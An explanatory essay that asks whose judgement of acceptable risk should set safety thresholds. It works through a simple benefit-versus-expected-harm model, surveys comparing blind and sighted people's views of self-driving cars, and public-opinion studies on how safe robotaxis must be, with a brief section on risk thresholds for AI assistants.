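# Whose Judgement of Acceptable Risk Should Set AI Safety Thresholds? Disabled People, Self-Driving Cars and AI Assistants

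## How people decide that a risk is acceptable

A safety threshold is the level of risk above which a company may not release a system, or the system may not do a certain thing. Regulators have long set such thresholds for aircraft, nuclear plants and rocket launches, and governments and companies have begun to set them for artificial intelligence. Each threshold depends on somebody's judgement of how much risk is worth running, and people differ in that judgement. Some disabled people stand to gain far more from a new technology than the typical user, and in surveys, blind people and people with low vision (sight that is impaired even with glasses) favour self-driving cars more than sighted people do. This raises the question of whose judgement a threshold should follow.

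Suppose that Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, offers a blind person and a sighted person the same trip across town in a robotaxi, a self-driving car that people hire by the ride. Waymo's driverless service reached 14 American cities in September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Both people would face the same chance of a crash, but the sighted person could also drive herself or call an Uber, while the blind person cannot drive and may be refused by an Uber driver. *Robotaxis could be revolutionary for blind people* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that Olivia Norman, who uses a guide dog, told a hearing in Washington DC in July 2026 that Uber and Lyft drivers refuse her around half the time. It also cites an online survey from 2023 and 2024 in which 73% of ride-hail users with guide dogs said that drivers had dropped their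 trips.

Each of the two has to make an acceptability judgement, which means deciding whether a risk is worth taking, given what she gains and what else she could do. They could easily reach different judgements about the same car.

### A simple rule

Let B be what a person gains from the ride over her next-best option, p the probability that the ride harms her, and H how bad that harm would be, in the same units as B. She accepts the ride if

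B > p × H.

The right-hand side is the expected harm. A harm of 1,000,000 units with a one-in-a-million chance of happening weighs as much as the certain loss of 1 unit. Dividing both sides by H gives a ceiling on p:

highest acceptable probability = B ÷ H.

This ceiling is her maximum acceptable risk for that ride.

Suppose both riders put the harm of a fatal crash (H) at 1,000,000 units and the value of the robotaxi trip at 12. The sighted rider could drive herself, which is worth 10 to her, so her B is 2. The blind rider's next-best option is a ride-hail car that may leave her on the kerb, which is worth only 2 to her, so her B is 10. (If the next-best option has its own dangers, such as a wait on a dark street, it is worth less and B is higher.) The sighted rider will therefore accept a fatal crash risk of at most 2 in a million per ride, and the blind rider 10 in a million. If the true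 risk is 5 in a million, the expected harm is 5 units, so the blind rider takes the robotaxi and the sighted rider doesn't. Neither has made a mistake, and the blind rider does not value her life any less, since H is the same for both.

The units are arbitrary because only the ratio of B to H matters. The numbers are also far looser than real thresholds. Someone who took 500 rides a year, each with a 10 in a million risk of death, would have about a 1 in 200 chance of dying each year. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that many regulators cap an individual's risk of death at one in a million a year.

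A regulator might set a single safety threshold for the robotaxi service based on a default user, the typical, usually non-disabled person whose needs and caution rule-makers take as standard. If so, she will set the limit near 2 in a million, and a service with a risk of 5 in a million will not be allowed to operate. This does not affect the sighted rider, who would have refused the ride anyway, but it denies the blind rider a ride that she judged worth its risk.

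This doesn't show that the regulator should defer to the blind rider, because the risk people accept can differ from the risk they ought to accept, even by their own standards. If she believes that p is 1 in a million when it is really 50 in a million, she will accept a ride that, by her own values, she should refuse. Her acceptance may also depend on other people behaving badly. Blind people have a legal right to bring guide dogs into taxis, but as Kagan-Kans notes, Uber and Lyft drivers often ignore it. If drivers obeyed the law, her B might fall from 10 to 2, and the ride at 5 in a million would no longer be worth taking. Her decision is reasonable given the options she has, but it is fair to say that she ought to have had better ones. The rule also counts only harm to the rider, not to bystanders such as a pedestrian crossing in front of the car.

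### Four reasons for disagreement

Two people can disagree about the same ride because they differ in the benefit they get, in how bad they think the harm is, in how probable they think it is, or in their attitude to risk itself. The simple rule has no term for attitude to risk. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, use a formula that does:

risk taking = perceived benefit − b × perceived risk,

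where b measures how heavily a person weighs risk against benefit. If perceived risk is p times H and b is 1, this reduces to the simple rule. With a larger b the person is more cautious, and her ceiling drops to B ÷ (b × H). The table starts from the sighted rider, with B at 2, H at 1,000,000 and b at 1, and changes one thing at a time.

| What differs | Example | Highest acceptable probability per ride |
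| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit, including worse alternatives | B is 10 | 10 in a million |
| View of the harm | H is 500,000 | 4 in a million |
| Belief about the probability | She thinks p is 1 in a million, where others think it is 5 | Still 2 in a million, but she now accepts the ride |
| Attitude to risk | b is 2 | 1 in a million |

Benefit also differs among disabled people. Kagan-Kans points out that no self-driving car on the market comes built for wheelchairs. A wheelchair user who cannot board gets no benefit from the service (B is zero), so no risk from it is worth taking for them.

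People's views of a harm vary because they consider more than the number of deaths. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, a review from the early 1980s, found that experts' ratings of "risk" closely follow technical estimates of yearly fatalities. Laypeople can estimate fatalities fairly well when asked, but their ratings of risk also depend on other factors, such as whether a hazard could cause a catastrophe or threaten future generations. Fox-Glassman and Weber saw the same pattern decades later. Their American respondents gave nuclear power an average risk score of 64 and motor vehicles 50, although cars kill many more people. A blind person could even be more cautious about a robotaxi ride than a sighted person, because a drop-off on the wrong side of a busy road may be dangerous for a blind rider but only a nuisance for a sighted one.

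People can agree on the highest risk they would accept and still disagree about how likely harm is. Two riders might both accept a risk of 2 in a million but disagree about whether a self-driving car meets that limit. Crash data could in principle settle their disagreement, but it can't determine how much a ride is worth to someone who can't drive.

Attitude to risk is the easiest of the four to invoke and probably the hardest to demonstrate. People are often bold in one part of life and timid in another, say in sport and with money. Research that Fox-Glassman and Weber review can explain such differences by what people think the risks and benefits are in each domain, with b held constant. (Formal models of risk attitude go well beyond a single multiplier, but the difficulty of telling attitude apart from everything else remains.)

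Risk tolerance here means how much risk a person will accept for a given benefit. The two riders in the worked example have the same risk tolerance, because either would accept a risk of 2 in a million for a benefit of 2 and 10 in a million for a benefit of 10. So if blind people are keener on robotaxis, that alone does not show that they tolerate more risk, because their larger benefit might explain the whole difference. A study would have to hold the benefit fixed to show a difference in tolerance. The US standards body NIST uses "risk tolerances" differently, to mean the thresholds that an organisation sets.

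### Asking people and watching what they choose

Researchers can find out which risks people accept either by asking them, which yields expressed preferences, or by looking at what they choose, which yields revealed preferences.

Revealed preference entered risk research in 1969, when the American engineer Chauncey Starr compared accident records with estimates of benefit for common activities. As Slovic and colleagues describe it, he assumed that society had arrived by trial and error at an "essentially optimum" balance of the two. He concluded that the public accepts risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones with the same benefit. He also concluded that the risk people accept rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would justify about eight times the risk, rather than twice the risk as under the simple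 rule.

Starr's numbers did not hold up well when Otway and Cohen (1975) reanalysed his data in *Revealed Preferences*. Part of the evidence for the cube relation was that miners in more dangerous jobs earned more, but Starr had treated the whole wage as payment for danger. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2.00 an hour as pay for the work itself, the relation between risk and benefit became close to a straight line, as expected under the simple rule. The best fit was a power of 1.8 for voluntary activities and about the sixth power for involuntary ones, although the second figure came from only three data points. The two fitted curves crossed, so the data could not support a fixed ratio of 1,000 between voluntary and involuntary risks. The estimates of benefit were also shaky. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per American per year, but another reasonable method gave about $100.

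Only the direction of the relationship between risk and benefit holds up. People do seem to accept more risk where they gain more, and Slovic and colleagues report that studies of expressed preference also support this.

Doubts about Starr's assumptions prompted the first of those studies, a 1978 questionnaire. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated it online in 2013 with 83 Americans and the same 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to handguns. Participants said whether the present risk of each was too high, acceptable, or could be higher, and then by what factor it would have to change to reach an acceptable level. The instructions defined an acceptable level as one that is "good enough", where more safety would not be worth what it takes to achieve. They also described the task as "difficult, if not impossible". It took about 90 minutes and paid $3, so one shouldn't rely heavily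 on any single answer.

The two methods lead to different conclusions about whether existing risks are acceptable. Starr took the existing balance of risk and benefit to be about right. But Slovic and colleagues found across many studies that, when asked, people say the risks of most activities are too high. If those answers are sincere, people put up with many risks that they do not endorse.

The robotaxi case shows how that can happen. Norman keeps ordering Ubers even though some drivers refuse her. Her orders show that she needs to get around, but reveal very little about whether she finds the service acceptable. Revealed preference has the advantage of using choices that have consequences for the people who make them, but those choices depend on what is available and what people know. The method also can't be used where a product isn't available. Washington's council spent part of 2026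 considering a bill to allow robotaxis from 2028, and until such a law passes, nobody there can show by riding that they think the risk is worth it. Researchers can survey residents now, but the answers have no consequences for them, and they have to imagine both the ride and its danger.

Regulators have occasionally used revealed preference. Koessler and colleagues describe British regulators who looked at the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving, and American nuclear regulators who compared nuclear power with coal. Most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries. A few, notably in shipping, have worked out costs and benefits systematically. That method is closest to the simple rule, because a greater benefit can justify a less strict threshold.

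### Two kinds of threshold for AI

A product threshold is a safety threshold for everyday behaviour. An AI assistant is a general-purpose AI system that answers questions, describes images or acts for its user. For example, a product threshold might set how accurate an assistant must be before it reads out the dose on a medicine bottle to someone who cannot see the label. Developers make many such choices when they write specifications for how their models should behave. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that these specifications guide the people who train and evaluate the models.

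A severe-risk threshold covers harms to very many people. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a system and so accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon.

Older industries often express severe-risk thresholds as probabilities. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. AI companies rarely set comparable limits. Ziosi and colleagues found in April 2026 that they mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of model performance that trigger extra safety measures. Capabilities are easier to measure than risk, and Koessler and colleagues think that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision. But a company that releases a model accepts some probability of harm, whether or not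 it has estimated that probability. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies state how much risk would be too much and use that limit to help set capability thresholds. They regard regulators as the most legitimate people to set the limit. Ziosi and colleagues say that how to tie these limits to actual harms is still an open problem, and they include affected members of the public among those who should work on it.

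## What blind and sighted people say about self-driving cars

The two riders in the worked example are fictional, as are the risks of 2 and 10 in a million that they would accept. At least five surveys have compared the views of real blind and low-vision (BLV) people on self-driving cars with those of sighted or non-disabled people. In all five, BLV people were more enthusiastic on at least one measure. But the researchers mostly set out to measure how much people liked the technology, and a person can like it more without accepting more danger from it.

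### The German comparison

The most detailed comparison comes from Germany. In *Comparing autonomous vehicle acceptance of German residents with and without visual impairments*, Kacperski, Kutzner and Vogel (2024) gave two groups the same online questionnaire. The national association of blind and partially sighted people shared the link on its social networks and offered no payment, while a commercial survey panel paid its members to answer. The researchers excluded anyone in the first group who reported no visual impairment, and anyone in either group outside the ages of 18 to 67. That left 114 visually impaired respondents, 75 of them blind, and 117 panel respondents without visual impairments. None of them had any experience of self-driving cars, and all based their answers on a short description of a car whose computer steers, accelerates and brakes.

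Respondents rated self-driving cars overall on seven-point scales. They gave a general verdict, from very bad to very good, and rated their feelings, such as whether the idea of widespread use felt good. They also rated the consequences they expected from using a self-driving car, such as whether they would meet friends and family more or less often. The researchers coded these answers from −3 to 3, with 0 for no change, and grouped items whose answers correlated into five factors. Among these, independence covers freedom of decision, social life and work, and efficiency covers the speed and length of trips.

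| Average rating | Visually impaired | Panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General verdict (1 to 7) | 5.36 | 3.86 |
| Feelings (1 to 7) | 5.11 | 3.87 |
| Expected change in independence (−3 to 3) | 1.09 | 0.06 |
| Expected change in efficiency | 1.13 | −0.01 |
| Expected change in sustainability | 1.13 | 0.61 |
| Expected change in safety | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Expected change in privacy | −1.11 | −1.52 |

The panel's general opinion of self-driving cars averaged close to the midpoint of 4, and the visually impaired group's was a point and a half higher. That gap is about 0.8 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread), which is large for a survey of attitudes. The groups were much closer on safety. Both expected safer roads on average, though 22% of the visually impaired respondents and 34% of the panel thought safety would get worse.

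Respondents who gave a high safety score were predicting fewer accidents, not agreeing to accept more. If anything, this result counts against the idea that blind people are more willing to take risks, since someone who supports self-driving cars because she thinks they are safer hasn't shown any such willingness.

Kacperski and colleagues then used mediation analysis to look for what explained the gap in the overall ratings. Suppose that visually impaired people expect more independence from the cars, and that in both groups, people who expect more independence rate the cars higher. Expected independence then accounts for part of the gap. The size of that part is the difference in expected independence between the groups, multiplied by how much ratings rise with each extra point of expected independence. The researchers did this for all five factors at once, holding age, gender, education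 and income constant.

Expected independence accounted for the largest share of the gap between blind and sighted people's overall opinions of self-driving cars, followed by expected safety. A rough calculation from the published coefficients gives shares of around 30% and 20%, which leaves much of the gap unexplained. The other three factors had no clear effect.

Expected safety had the largest effect on respondents' feelings about the cars and expected sustainability had a small one, while expected independence had no detectable effect. Blind respondents still felt more positive about the cars than sighted respondents did (5.11 against 3.87), so the lack of an independence effect doesn't mean that they see the cars as useful but feel no warmth towards them. The wording of the question may be a better explanation. The feelings item that the article quotes is about large parts of the population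 using the cars, which has less to do with a respondent's own independence than with road deaths or exhaust fumes. The result is also statistically fragile, because expected independence and expected efficiency had a correlation of 0.87, which makes their effects very hard to separate with 231 respondents.

Respondents also rated how important each consequence was to them, and for this analysis the researchers multiplied each expectation by its importance rating. So independence could explain part of the gap because blind people expect more of it, because they care more about it, or both. The table shows only that they expect more. The article's main results don't give separate group averages for importance, although the simple rule depends on how much a person values a benefit.

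A bigger worry is that the visually impaired group volunteered for an unpaid survey that took them 49 minutes on average, against 21 for the panel. Screen readers probably account for some of the extra time, but people with no interest in self-driving cars had little reason to finish. The volunteers were also better educated than the panel. Kacperski and colleagues think the volunteers probably had more time, equipment and technical knowledge than most visually impaired people.

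The researchers also cannot rule out that a general optimism raised all of the visually impaired group's answers. The group averages allow a rough check. A passenger's eyesight has no obvious bearing on a car's emissions or on what happens to its data, yet the visually impaired group was more optimistic about both, by about a third of a standard deviation. If that is the size of the general optimism, it could account for the whole safety gap, which is about as large, but not for the gaps of around 0.8 standard deviations on independence and efficiency. The belief that self-driving cars will be useful therefore looks specific to blind people's situation, while the belief that they will be safe may be part of a general optimism about the technology.

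### Other countries and other disabilities

PAsCAL, the European project that funded the German study, also ran a much larger survey. The European Blind Union reports in a 2022 news item, *In the driving seat*, that 1,030 of the 5,659 respondents were blind or partially sighted, and that they had a stronger intention to use self-driving cars than sighted people. They expected gains in safety, independence and affordability, among other things, but not in privacy. Much of this matches the German findings, and the sample has a similar weakness, because the union's national members collected more than 800 of the responses.

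The union mentions one exception, visually impaired people aged 18 to 29, who did not have a higher intention to use the cars than sighted people. The German study had only nine visually impaired respondents under 30, too few to confirm this. Perhaps young sighted people are keen enough to close the gap, but the evidence on age is mixed, since older respondents in Germany were more positive than younger ones.

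In the United States, the American Foundation for the Blind surveyed 1,735 adults between July and October 2025, of whom 1,070 had a disability or a chronic health condition. *Navigating Toward AI* (Heydarian, Whistler and Silverman, 2026) reports that 47% of blind and low-vision respondents called it "extremely important" that companies develop self-driving cars, against 12% of sighted respondents. The figures rise to 74% and 41% when they include those who called it somewhat important. No other disability group differed markedly from non-disabled people. Among all disabled respondents, 22% chose the top rating, so it would be wrong to call disabled people in general enthusiasts. A majority of all respondents valued good public transport more highly than self-driving cars.

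A Michigan survey strengthens that warning. In *Autonomous vehicles and mobility for people with special needs*, Kassens-Noor, Cai and colleagues (2021) avoided most of the self-selection in the other surveys by sending two research assistants onto buses run by 26 transit agencies. The assistants asked every adult passenger to take part, read the questions aloud to those who needed it, and got answers from 86.7%, or 1,861 people. They asked passengers whether they would ride in a driverless bus or shuttle if their transit agency ran one.

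Among riders with no disability, 54% said yes, compared with 62% of riders with a visual impairment and 37% of riders with a mobility disability. With age, income and other characteristics held constant, the odds of a yes were 2.8 times as high for visually impaired riders as for riders with no disability. But only 39 visually impaired riders answered, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from barely above 1 to about 7. The lower willingness of people with mobility disabilities is better established, since about 250 of them answered.

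Kassens-Noor and colleagues also asked passengers to describe in their own words how they felt about self-driving vehicles. Of the disabled riders who replied, 56% were negative and 23% positive. Even among visually impaired riders, 18 were negative and 14 positive, a much less favourable response than that of the German volunteers. This may be because the researchers asked everyone on the bus instead of waiting for volunteers. Nearly three quarters of the riders also had household incomes under $20,000, and they answered in 2019 and early 2020, when few people had seen a robotaxi.

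What riders gain or lose also depends on the type of vehicle. A driverless bus runs the same route as the old one, but without the driver. Several passengers said that they needed or preferred human help, and one asked what would happen if she had a seizure with nobody there. For such a rider the benefit (B in the simple rule) may well be negative, in which case no level of safety would make the change worthwhile. A robotaxi gives a blind person a trip that she could not drive herself, so the two surveys partly cover different trade-offs.

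### Not driving or not seeing

Most BLV people cannot drive, so their enthusiasm might have more to do with lacking a car they can use than with their sight. The German figures cannot separate these explanations, because 92 of the 114 visually impaired respondents had no driving licence, compared with 6 of 117 in the panel, and the researchers did not control for driving.

In the American survey, 37% of nondrivers called the development of self-driving cars extremely important, compared with 11% of drivers. Much of this gap seems to arise because most of the nondrivers were blind or had low vision (BLV). About 21% of the sample, some 360 people, were BLV, and 83% of them did not drive, so they made up roughly 300 of the 502 nondrivers. About 186 nondrivers gave the top rating. If the BLV nondrivers gave it as often as BLV people in general (47%), they account for about 141 of the 186. That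 leaves 45 of the other 200 nondrivers, or 22%. The figure would be lower still if BLV people who don't drive are keener than the few who do, which seems likely.

In this sample, sighted people who don't drive are perhaps a little keener on self-driving cars than drivers are, but much less keen than BLV people. This fits with what Heydarian and colleagues found among physically disabled people, 43% of whom did not drive. As a group, their answers did not differ markedly from those of non-disabled people, probably partly because many of them can't get into the cars. Only 9 of the 159 had ever ridden in one.

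Kuborn and Hassan (2024), in *The impact of vision loss on attitudes toward autonomous vehicles*, examined how eyesight and driving relate to people's views of self-driving cars. They compared 65 blind, 68 visually impaired and 51 normally sighted people, using measures of eyesight such as sharpness and the width of the visual field. The less people could see, the more positive they were about self-driving cars. Whether and how people drove best predicted their intention to use the cars and the effect they expected on their quality of life, while the width of their visual field best predicted their general opinion and their trust.

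*Barriers and Facilitators of People with and without Disabilities*, which studied people before and after a ride in a driverless shuttle, found that active drivers had a lower intention to use such vehicles. Beran, Wu and Lei (2024), in *Preferences of individuals with different levels of visual impairment for autonomous vehicles*, found that visually impaired people generally preferred full automation, but that those with milder impairments also showed considerable trust in cars that automate only part of the driving. Someone with a milder impairment may still see well enough to take over the wheel, so a partly automated car can be useful to them, whereas a blind person would need a sighted driver to come along.

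The people keenest on self-driving cars are therefore those who lack a good way to travel and would be able to use one. Neither "disabled" nor "nondriver" describes this group well. If a regulator wanted to identify the people with most to gain, a rule built around disability in general would include many who expect no benefit.

### Sorting the answers by the four reasons

Differences in benefit, harm, the probability of harm or attitude to risk can lead people to disagree about the same ride. The evidence on benefit is by far the strongest. It includes the German results and *Willingness of people who are blind to accept autonomous vehicles* (Bennett, Vijaygopal and Kottasz, 2019), which asked 211 blind people to say everything that came into their minds about driverless vehicles. Software sorted the replies into themes that the researchers had not chosen in advance. The largest theme, hope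 for freedom and independence, made up 37% of the material. Scepticism that the cars would ever suit blind people made up 24%, fear about safety 21% and cost 18%.

People whose answers focused more on hope were more willing to travel in a self-driving car, and those who focused more on safety or cost were less willing. Scepticism made no clear difference. Blind people with a stronger desire for independence were both more hopeful and more willing, as one would expect if benefit drives the judgement. The researchers approached everyone two charities had listed as blind, and around three quarters or more agreed to take part, so self-selection is less of a worry than in Germany. However, the study had no sighted group, and hope may be just as common among sighted people who would like to be driven.

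Nearly all of these are benefits that people imagine. Heydarian and colleagues also questioned 165 people who had ridden in a self-driving car, 35 of them BLV. Only 49% of the BLV riders had found the experience fully accessible, compared with 75% of the sighted riders. The BLV riders had trouble finding the car, using its screens and getting out in a safe place, and one respondent had been left far from the destination "more times than I can count". Only 36% of all riders said they could afford a ride whenever they wanted one. A ride may therefore be worth less to a blind person than surveys of people who have never taken one suggest, and in the simple rule a smaller benefit lowers the risk worth accepting.

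Fear of what would follow a crash may make blind people more cautious. In the study by Bennett and colleagues, one respondent asked how a blind person could cope with an accident or with a car that simply stopped, and others feared being alone and helpless after a crash. The same collision could well be worse for someone who can't see the traffic around the wreck or find the way home. Under the simple rule, H would then be higher and the acceptable probability lower. But none of these researchers reports asking blind and sighted people to rate how bad the same crash would be.

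The results on probability conflict. German respondents with visual impairments expected a bigger improvement in safety than the panel did, though perhaps only out of general optimism. Kuborn and Hassan asked about nine concerns and found no difference between blind, visually impaired and sighted people, or between drivers and nondrivers. With 184 participants, they could have missed a small difference, but they saw no sign of one.

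The same person can also think the danger is low and still worry a great deal. Brinkley and Gilbert (2018), in *A Survey of Visually Impaired Consumers About Self-Driving Vehicles*, collected 516 usable responses from visually impaired Americans. Respondents were generally optimistic about the benefits, but a majority were concerned about the technology, particularly equipment failure, cars getting confused by unexpected situations, and encounters with pedestrians and bicycles. In the survey for a later paper by Brinkley and others, *Exploring the Needs, Preferences, and Concerns of Persons with Visual Impairments*, about 80% were confident that self-driving cars would reduce crashes and 93% worried about equipment failure, according to an online summary.

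A person can sincerely give both answers, since they may expect crashes to become rarer and still dread the kind that remains, especially if it involves a computer that nobody in the car can overrule. This makes answers to questions about "concern" hard to interpret, because a worried person could think a crash is likely, think it would be terrible, or be anxious by temperament.

There is also some sign that BLV people trust self-driving cars before they have evidence that the cars are safe. For *Designing for Dignity while Driving*, Ma, Gomez and colleagues (2025) drove 16 BLV people in Australia in a van that stood in for a self-driving car, with a silent human driver. They describe a high initial "faith" in the technology, although participants wanted a good deal of information during the ride before they would trust it. The group was tiny and hardly neutral, since the researchers excluded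 anyone with a valid driving licence and, before the ride, played a promotional video in which the head of a blind people's organisation explains why she uses Waymo. Still, if such faith is common, some of the enthusiasm for self-driving cars may rest on beliefs about safety that crash data could overturn.

There is almost no evidence on attitude to risk. Bennett and colleagues found that blind people who were generally anxious were less willing to travel in a self-driving car. This shows that temperament matters among blind people, as it presumably does among everyone else, but not whether blind people are bolder or more timid than sighted people.

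General optimism complicates all four reasons. In the shuttle study, more optimistic people were more accepting of the vehicles. BLV respondents in the American survey were also more hopeful that AI would make it easier to walk or use public transport (68% against 48%). That could reflect optimism about technology, but blind people also have more to gain from such improvements, so we cannot tell which explains the difference. Asking both groups about an invention that would help them equally would be a better test.

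### The missing rate of exchange

A larger expected benefit is enough to produce every gap described above, even if blind people are more cautious than sighted people. In the worked example, the sighted rider accepts a risk of up to 2 in a million and the blind rider up to 10 in a million. If the blind rider weighed risk twice as heavily as the sighted rider, her ceiling would fall to 5 in a million. At a true risk of 4 in a million, she would still take the ride and the sighted rider would still refuse, and she would still appear more enthusiastic in a survey.

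Researchers can measure risk tolerance with a choice experiment. Respondents choose repeatedly between imaginary services that differ in several ways at once, say in price, waiting time, accessibility and crash rate. From many such choices the researchers estimate how heavily each feature weighs. In a simple version,

appeal of a service = a × accessibility − s × crash rate,

with further terms for price and the rest. Dividing a by s gives the extra crash rate that respondents would accept for one more step of accessibility. Suppose that pick-up at the door adds 3 units of appeal, and that each additional crash per million miles takes away 2. People would then accept up to 1.5 more crashes per million miles in return for pick-up at the door. This is the ratio of B to H again, but estimated from choices.

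*People with disabilities' perceptions of autonomous vehicles as a viable transportation option* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2021), a Texas study, is the nearest attempt with disabled people. It began with focus groups and used them to design a survey with choice experiments for people with visual impairments or physical disabilities. A recruitment notice from Abilities Expo, *Weigh In on Self-Driving Cars*, invited adults living in Houston and Austin to take part. Most participants were highly accepting of self-driving vehicles despite concerns about accessibility, safety and reliability. Kacperski and colleagues, describing the experiment, say that these three factors were major predictors of whether people intended to use the vehicles, and that participants chose self-driving vehicles more often than other ways of travelling.

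So safety and access both counted. But in their abstract, Hwang and colleagues report how far people accept the vehicles, not the rate at which they would trade safety for access. Regulators could learn something from such a rate about the trade-off disabled people would accept, but not whether other people would accept a different one, because the experiment included only disabled people.

Researchers have asked the general public how safe self-driving cars ought to be, but three studies from 2025 and 2026 still do not report a crash rate that disabled people would accept. The American survey of 2025 asked how important self-driving cars were and how well rides had gone. The Queensland University of Technology (QUT, 2025) reported a survey of 343 Australians with disabilities about their experience of transport and their preferences for vehicle design, such as medium-sized cars with side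 entry. *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice* (2026) describes a choice experiment with 1,032 South Koreans that did vary the cars' safety performance, along with who is liable for an accident and how the car chooses between victims, but it studied consumers in general.

The surveys therefore give good evidence that BLV people expect more from self-driving cars than sighted people do, but hardly any that they have a higher risk tolerance. Their tolerance may be the same or lower. None of these studies measured their maximum acceptable risk for a robotaxi ride, which may well be higher because the ride is worth more to them.

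A conventional study could measure whether blind and sighted people differ in the risk they tolerate. It would recruit both groups in the same way, and include sighted people who don't drive and have equally poor alternatives. It would show everybody the same crash rates, next to the rate for human drivers, and separately ask what they believe the true rate is. Some of the choices would offer a benefit worth roughly the same to both groups, so that any difference in tolerance would show. Others would offer the ride itself, to find the highest risk each person would accept for it. The answers would still be hypothetical, and people are not used to thinking about differences of a few in a million.

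It would also need to ask people what risk they would accept as pedestrians. Kacperski and colleagues questioned people only as users of the cars, and they recommend that researchers also question visually impaired people as pedestrians. A blind woman who would accept 10 in a million for her own trip may want a much stricter limit for the cars that pass her at a crossing, because she gains nothing from a stranger's ride.

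## The case for one threshold for everyone

Passengers can choose whether to ride in a robotaxi, but everyone else on the road bears some of the risk without being given a choice. This is a natural argument for a single safety threshold that applies to every car and every trip. Supporters disagree about how to set it. Some would use the general public's judgement, while others would fix in advance a benchmark that doesn't depend on opinion, such as "safer than a human driver".

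### What the public asks for

The argument for following the public's judgement is democratic. Almost everybody uses the roads, hardly anybody can avoid the traffic, and no person's death counts for more than another's. If the public doesn't decide how much risk is too much, an engineer or an official will, and neither has special knowledge of what a trip is worth to other people. On this view, blind people have the same say as everyone else.

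Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, derived a public threshold of this kind from a survey of 499 people in China. Of these, 239 judged the risks of ordinary traffic, and the other 260 judged the same risks in a future where cars drive themselves. Respondents saw a series of yearly death rates, from 1 person in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million, and rated each one as never acceptable, hard to accept, easy to accept or fully acceptable. The researchers did not ask them how many times safer a self-driving car should be.

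The researchers counted the last two answers as acceptance and compared the share of people accepting each risk with how often the deaths occurred. The results lay close to a curve of the form

share accepting = a − c × log(death rate),

where a and c are constants estimated from the answers. Each tenfold rise in the death rate therefore costs about the same number of percentage points of support. With one curve for each kind of car, one can pick a level of support and read off the death rate that would get it. Half the respondents accepted 2.1 deaths per million people a year from ordinary cars but only 0.5 from self-driving cars, so at that level of support self-driving cars had to be about four times as safe. The average ratio across support levels from 30% to 80% was 4.7. This is the basis for the finding that people want self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers.

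In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and got a ratio of 5.5 for deaths. For injuries, the ratio was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China. The results for deaths are encouragingly similar, but neither sample is representative, because interviewers in both countries recruited people in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls.

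The ratios are more believable than the death rates respondents said they would accept. China's actual death rate was about 188 per million, roughly 90 times what half of the Chinese respondents would accept from ordinary cars. In South Korea the actual rate was more than eight times what half would accept. A regulator who took these answers literally would have to ban human drivers. The ratios are still informative if respondents in both groups understated the risk they would accept by about the same factor.

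Whether a regulator should follow public opinion also depends on why people hold machines to a higher standard. Liu, Wang and Vincent asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi ride, either with a human driver or in a self-driving car. Both groups read that the driving was as safe as the average for all human drivers. On ten-point scales, students in the self-driving group reported more fear and dread (6.3 against 4.0), less trust in the driving (5.4 against 6.4) and less acceptance of the risk (4.7 against 5.4). Mediation analysis, which the German researchers also used to explain the gap between blind and sighted people, linked the lower acceptance to lower trust but not to fear. A survey of 273 South Korean students gave the same result.

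Low trust may mean that the students doubted the safety level stated in the question. If so, part of the four-to-five ratio is a margin for doubt, which a good crash record could shrink. That part would not be evidence that people think a death caused by a machine is worse than one caused by a person.

In a further experiment, 120 South Koreans considered a self-driving taxi that was five times as safe as the average human driver. They accepted its risk as readily as the earlier students had accepted the risk of the human-driven taxi. So five times as safe seems to be enough, but the researchers didn't test taxis that were two or three times as safe, which might have been enough too.

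Many people also have an inflated view of their own driving. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked Americans how much safer than the average human driver a self-driving car would need to be before they would ride in it. Only 11% would accept a car that was 10% safer. The median respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as she did. In a second survey, the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers. People who believe this would see a car slightly safer than average as less safe than their own driving, and respondents who rated their own driving more highly did want a safer car.

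If overconfidence explains the public's high demands of self-driving cars, a regulator who follows the public's threshold may be following a mistake. Shariff and colleagues tried to correct this overconfidence by telling about half of 1,925 online participants that most people overrate themselves. Those participants put their own driving at the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd for the other participants, and they demanded less of human drivers. Their demands of self-driving cars did not measurably change. Overconfidence is therefore probably not the main reason for the high demands, and a defender of the public's judgement can fairly point out that the demands remained high after the correction.

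The surveys also asked about different things. Shariff and colleagues asked what people would ride in, while the 499 Chinese respondents judged how many deaths they would accept on the roads as a whole. Someone who would never ride in a robotaxi might not object to her neighbour riding in one. The 11% figure is therefore useful for predicting how many customers a company will have, but it is a poor guide to what the law should allow.

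### Fixing a benchmark in advance

Opinions about self-driving cars can change quickly. Shariff and colleagues cite polls by the American Automobile Association in which the share of people too afraid to ride in one rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018. Between the two polls, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. A single death is weak evidence of how dangerous a technology is, but if the threshold had followed public opinion, that death could have made it stricter. With a fixed threshold, companies know in advance what they have to achieve, and crash records can in principle show whether they have. The same threshold covers blind passengers, sighted passengers and pedestrians.

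The best-known argument for a modest benchmark comes from *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Kalra and Groves compared allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They argue that if more self-driving cars are on the road, the cars meet more situations, so their software improves faster, and people start to replace their old cars sooner.

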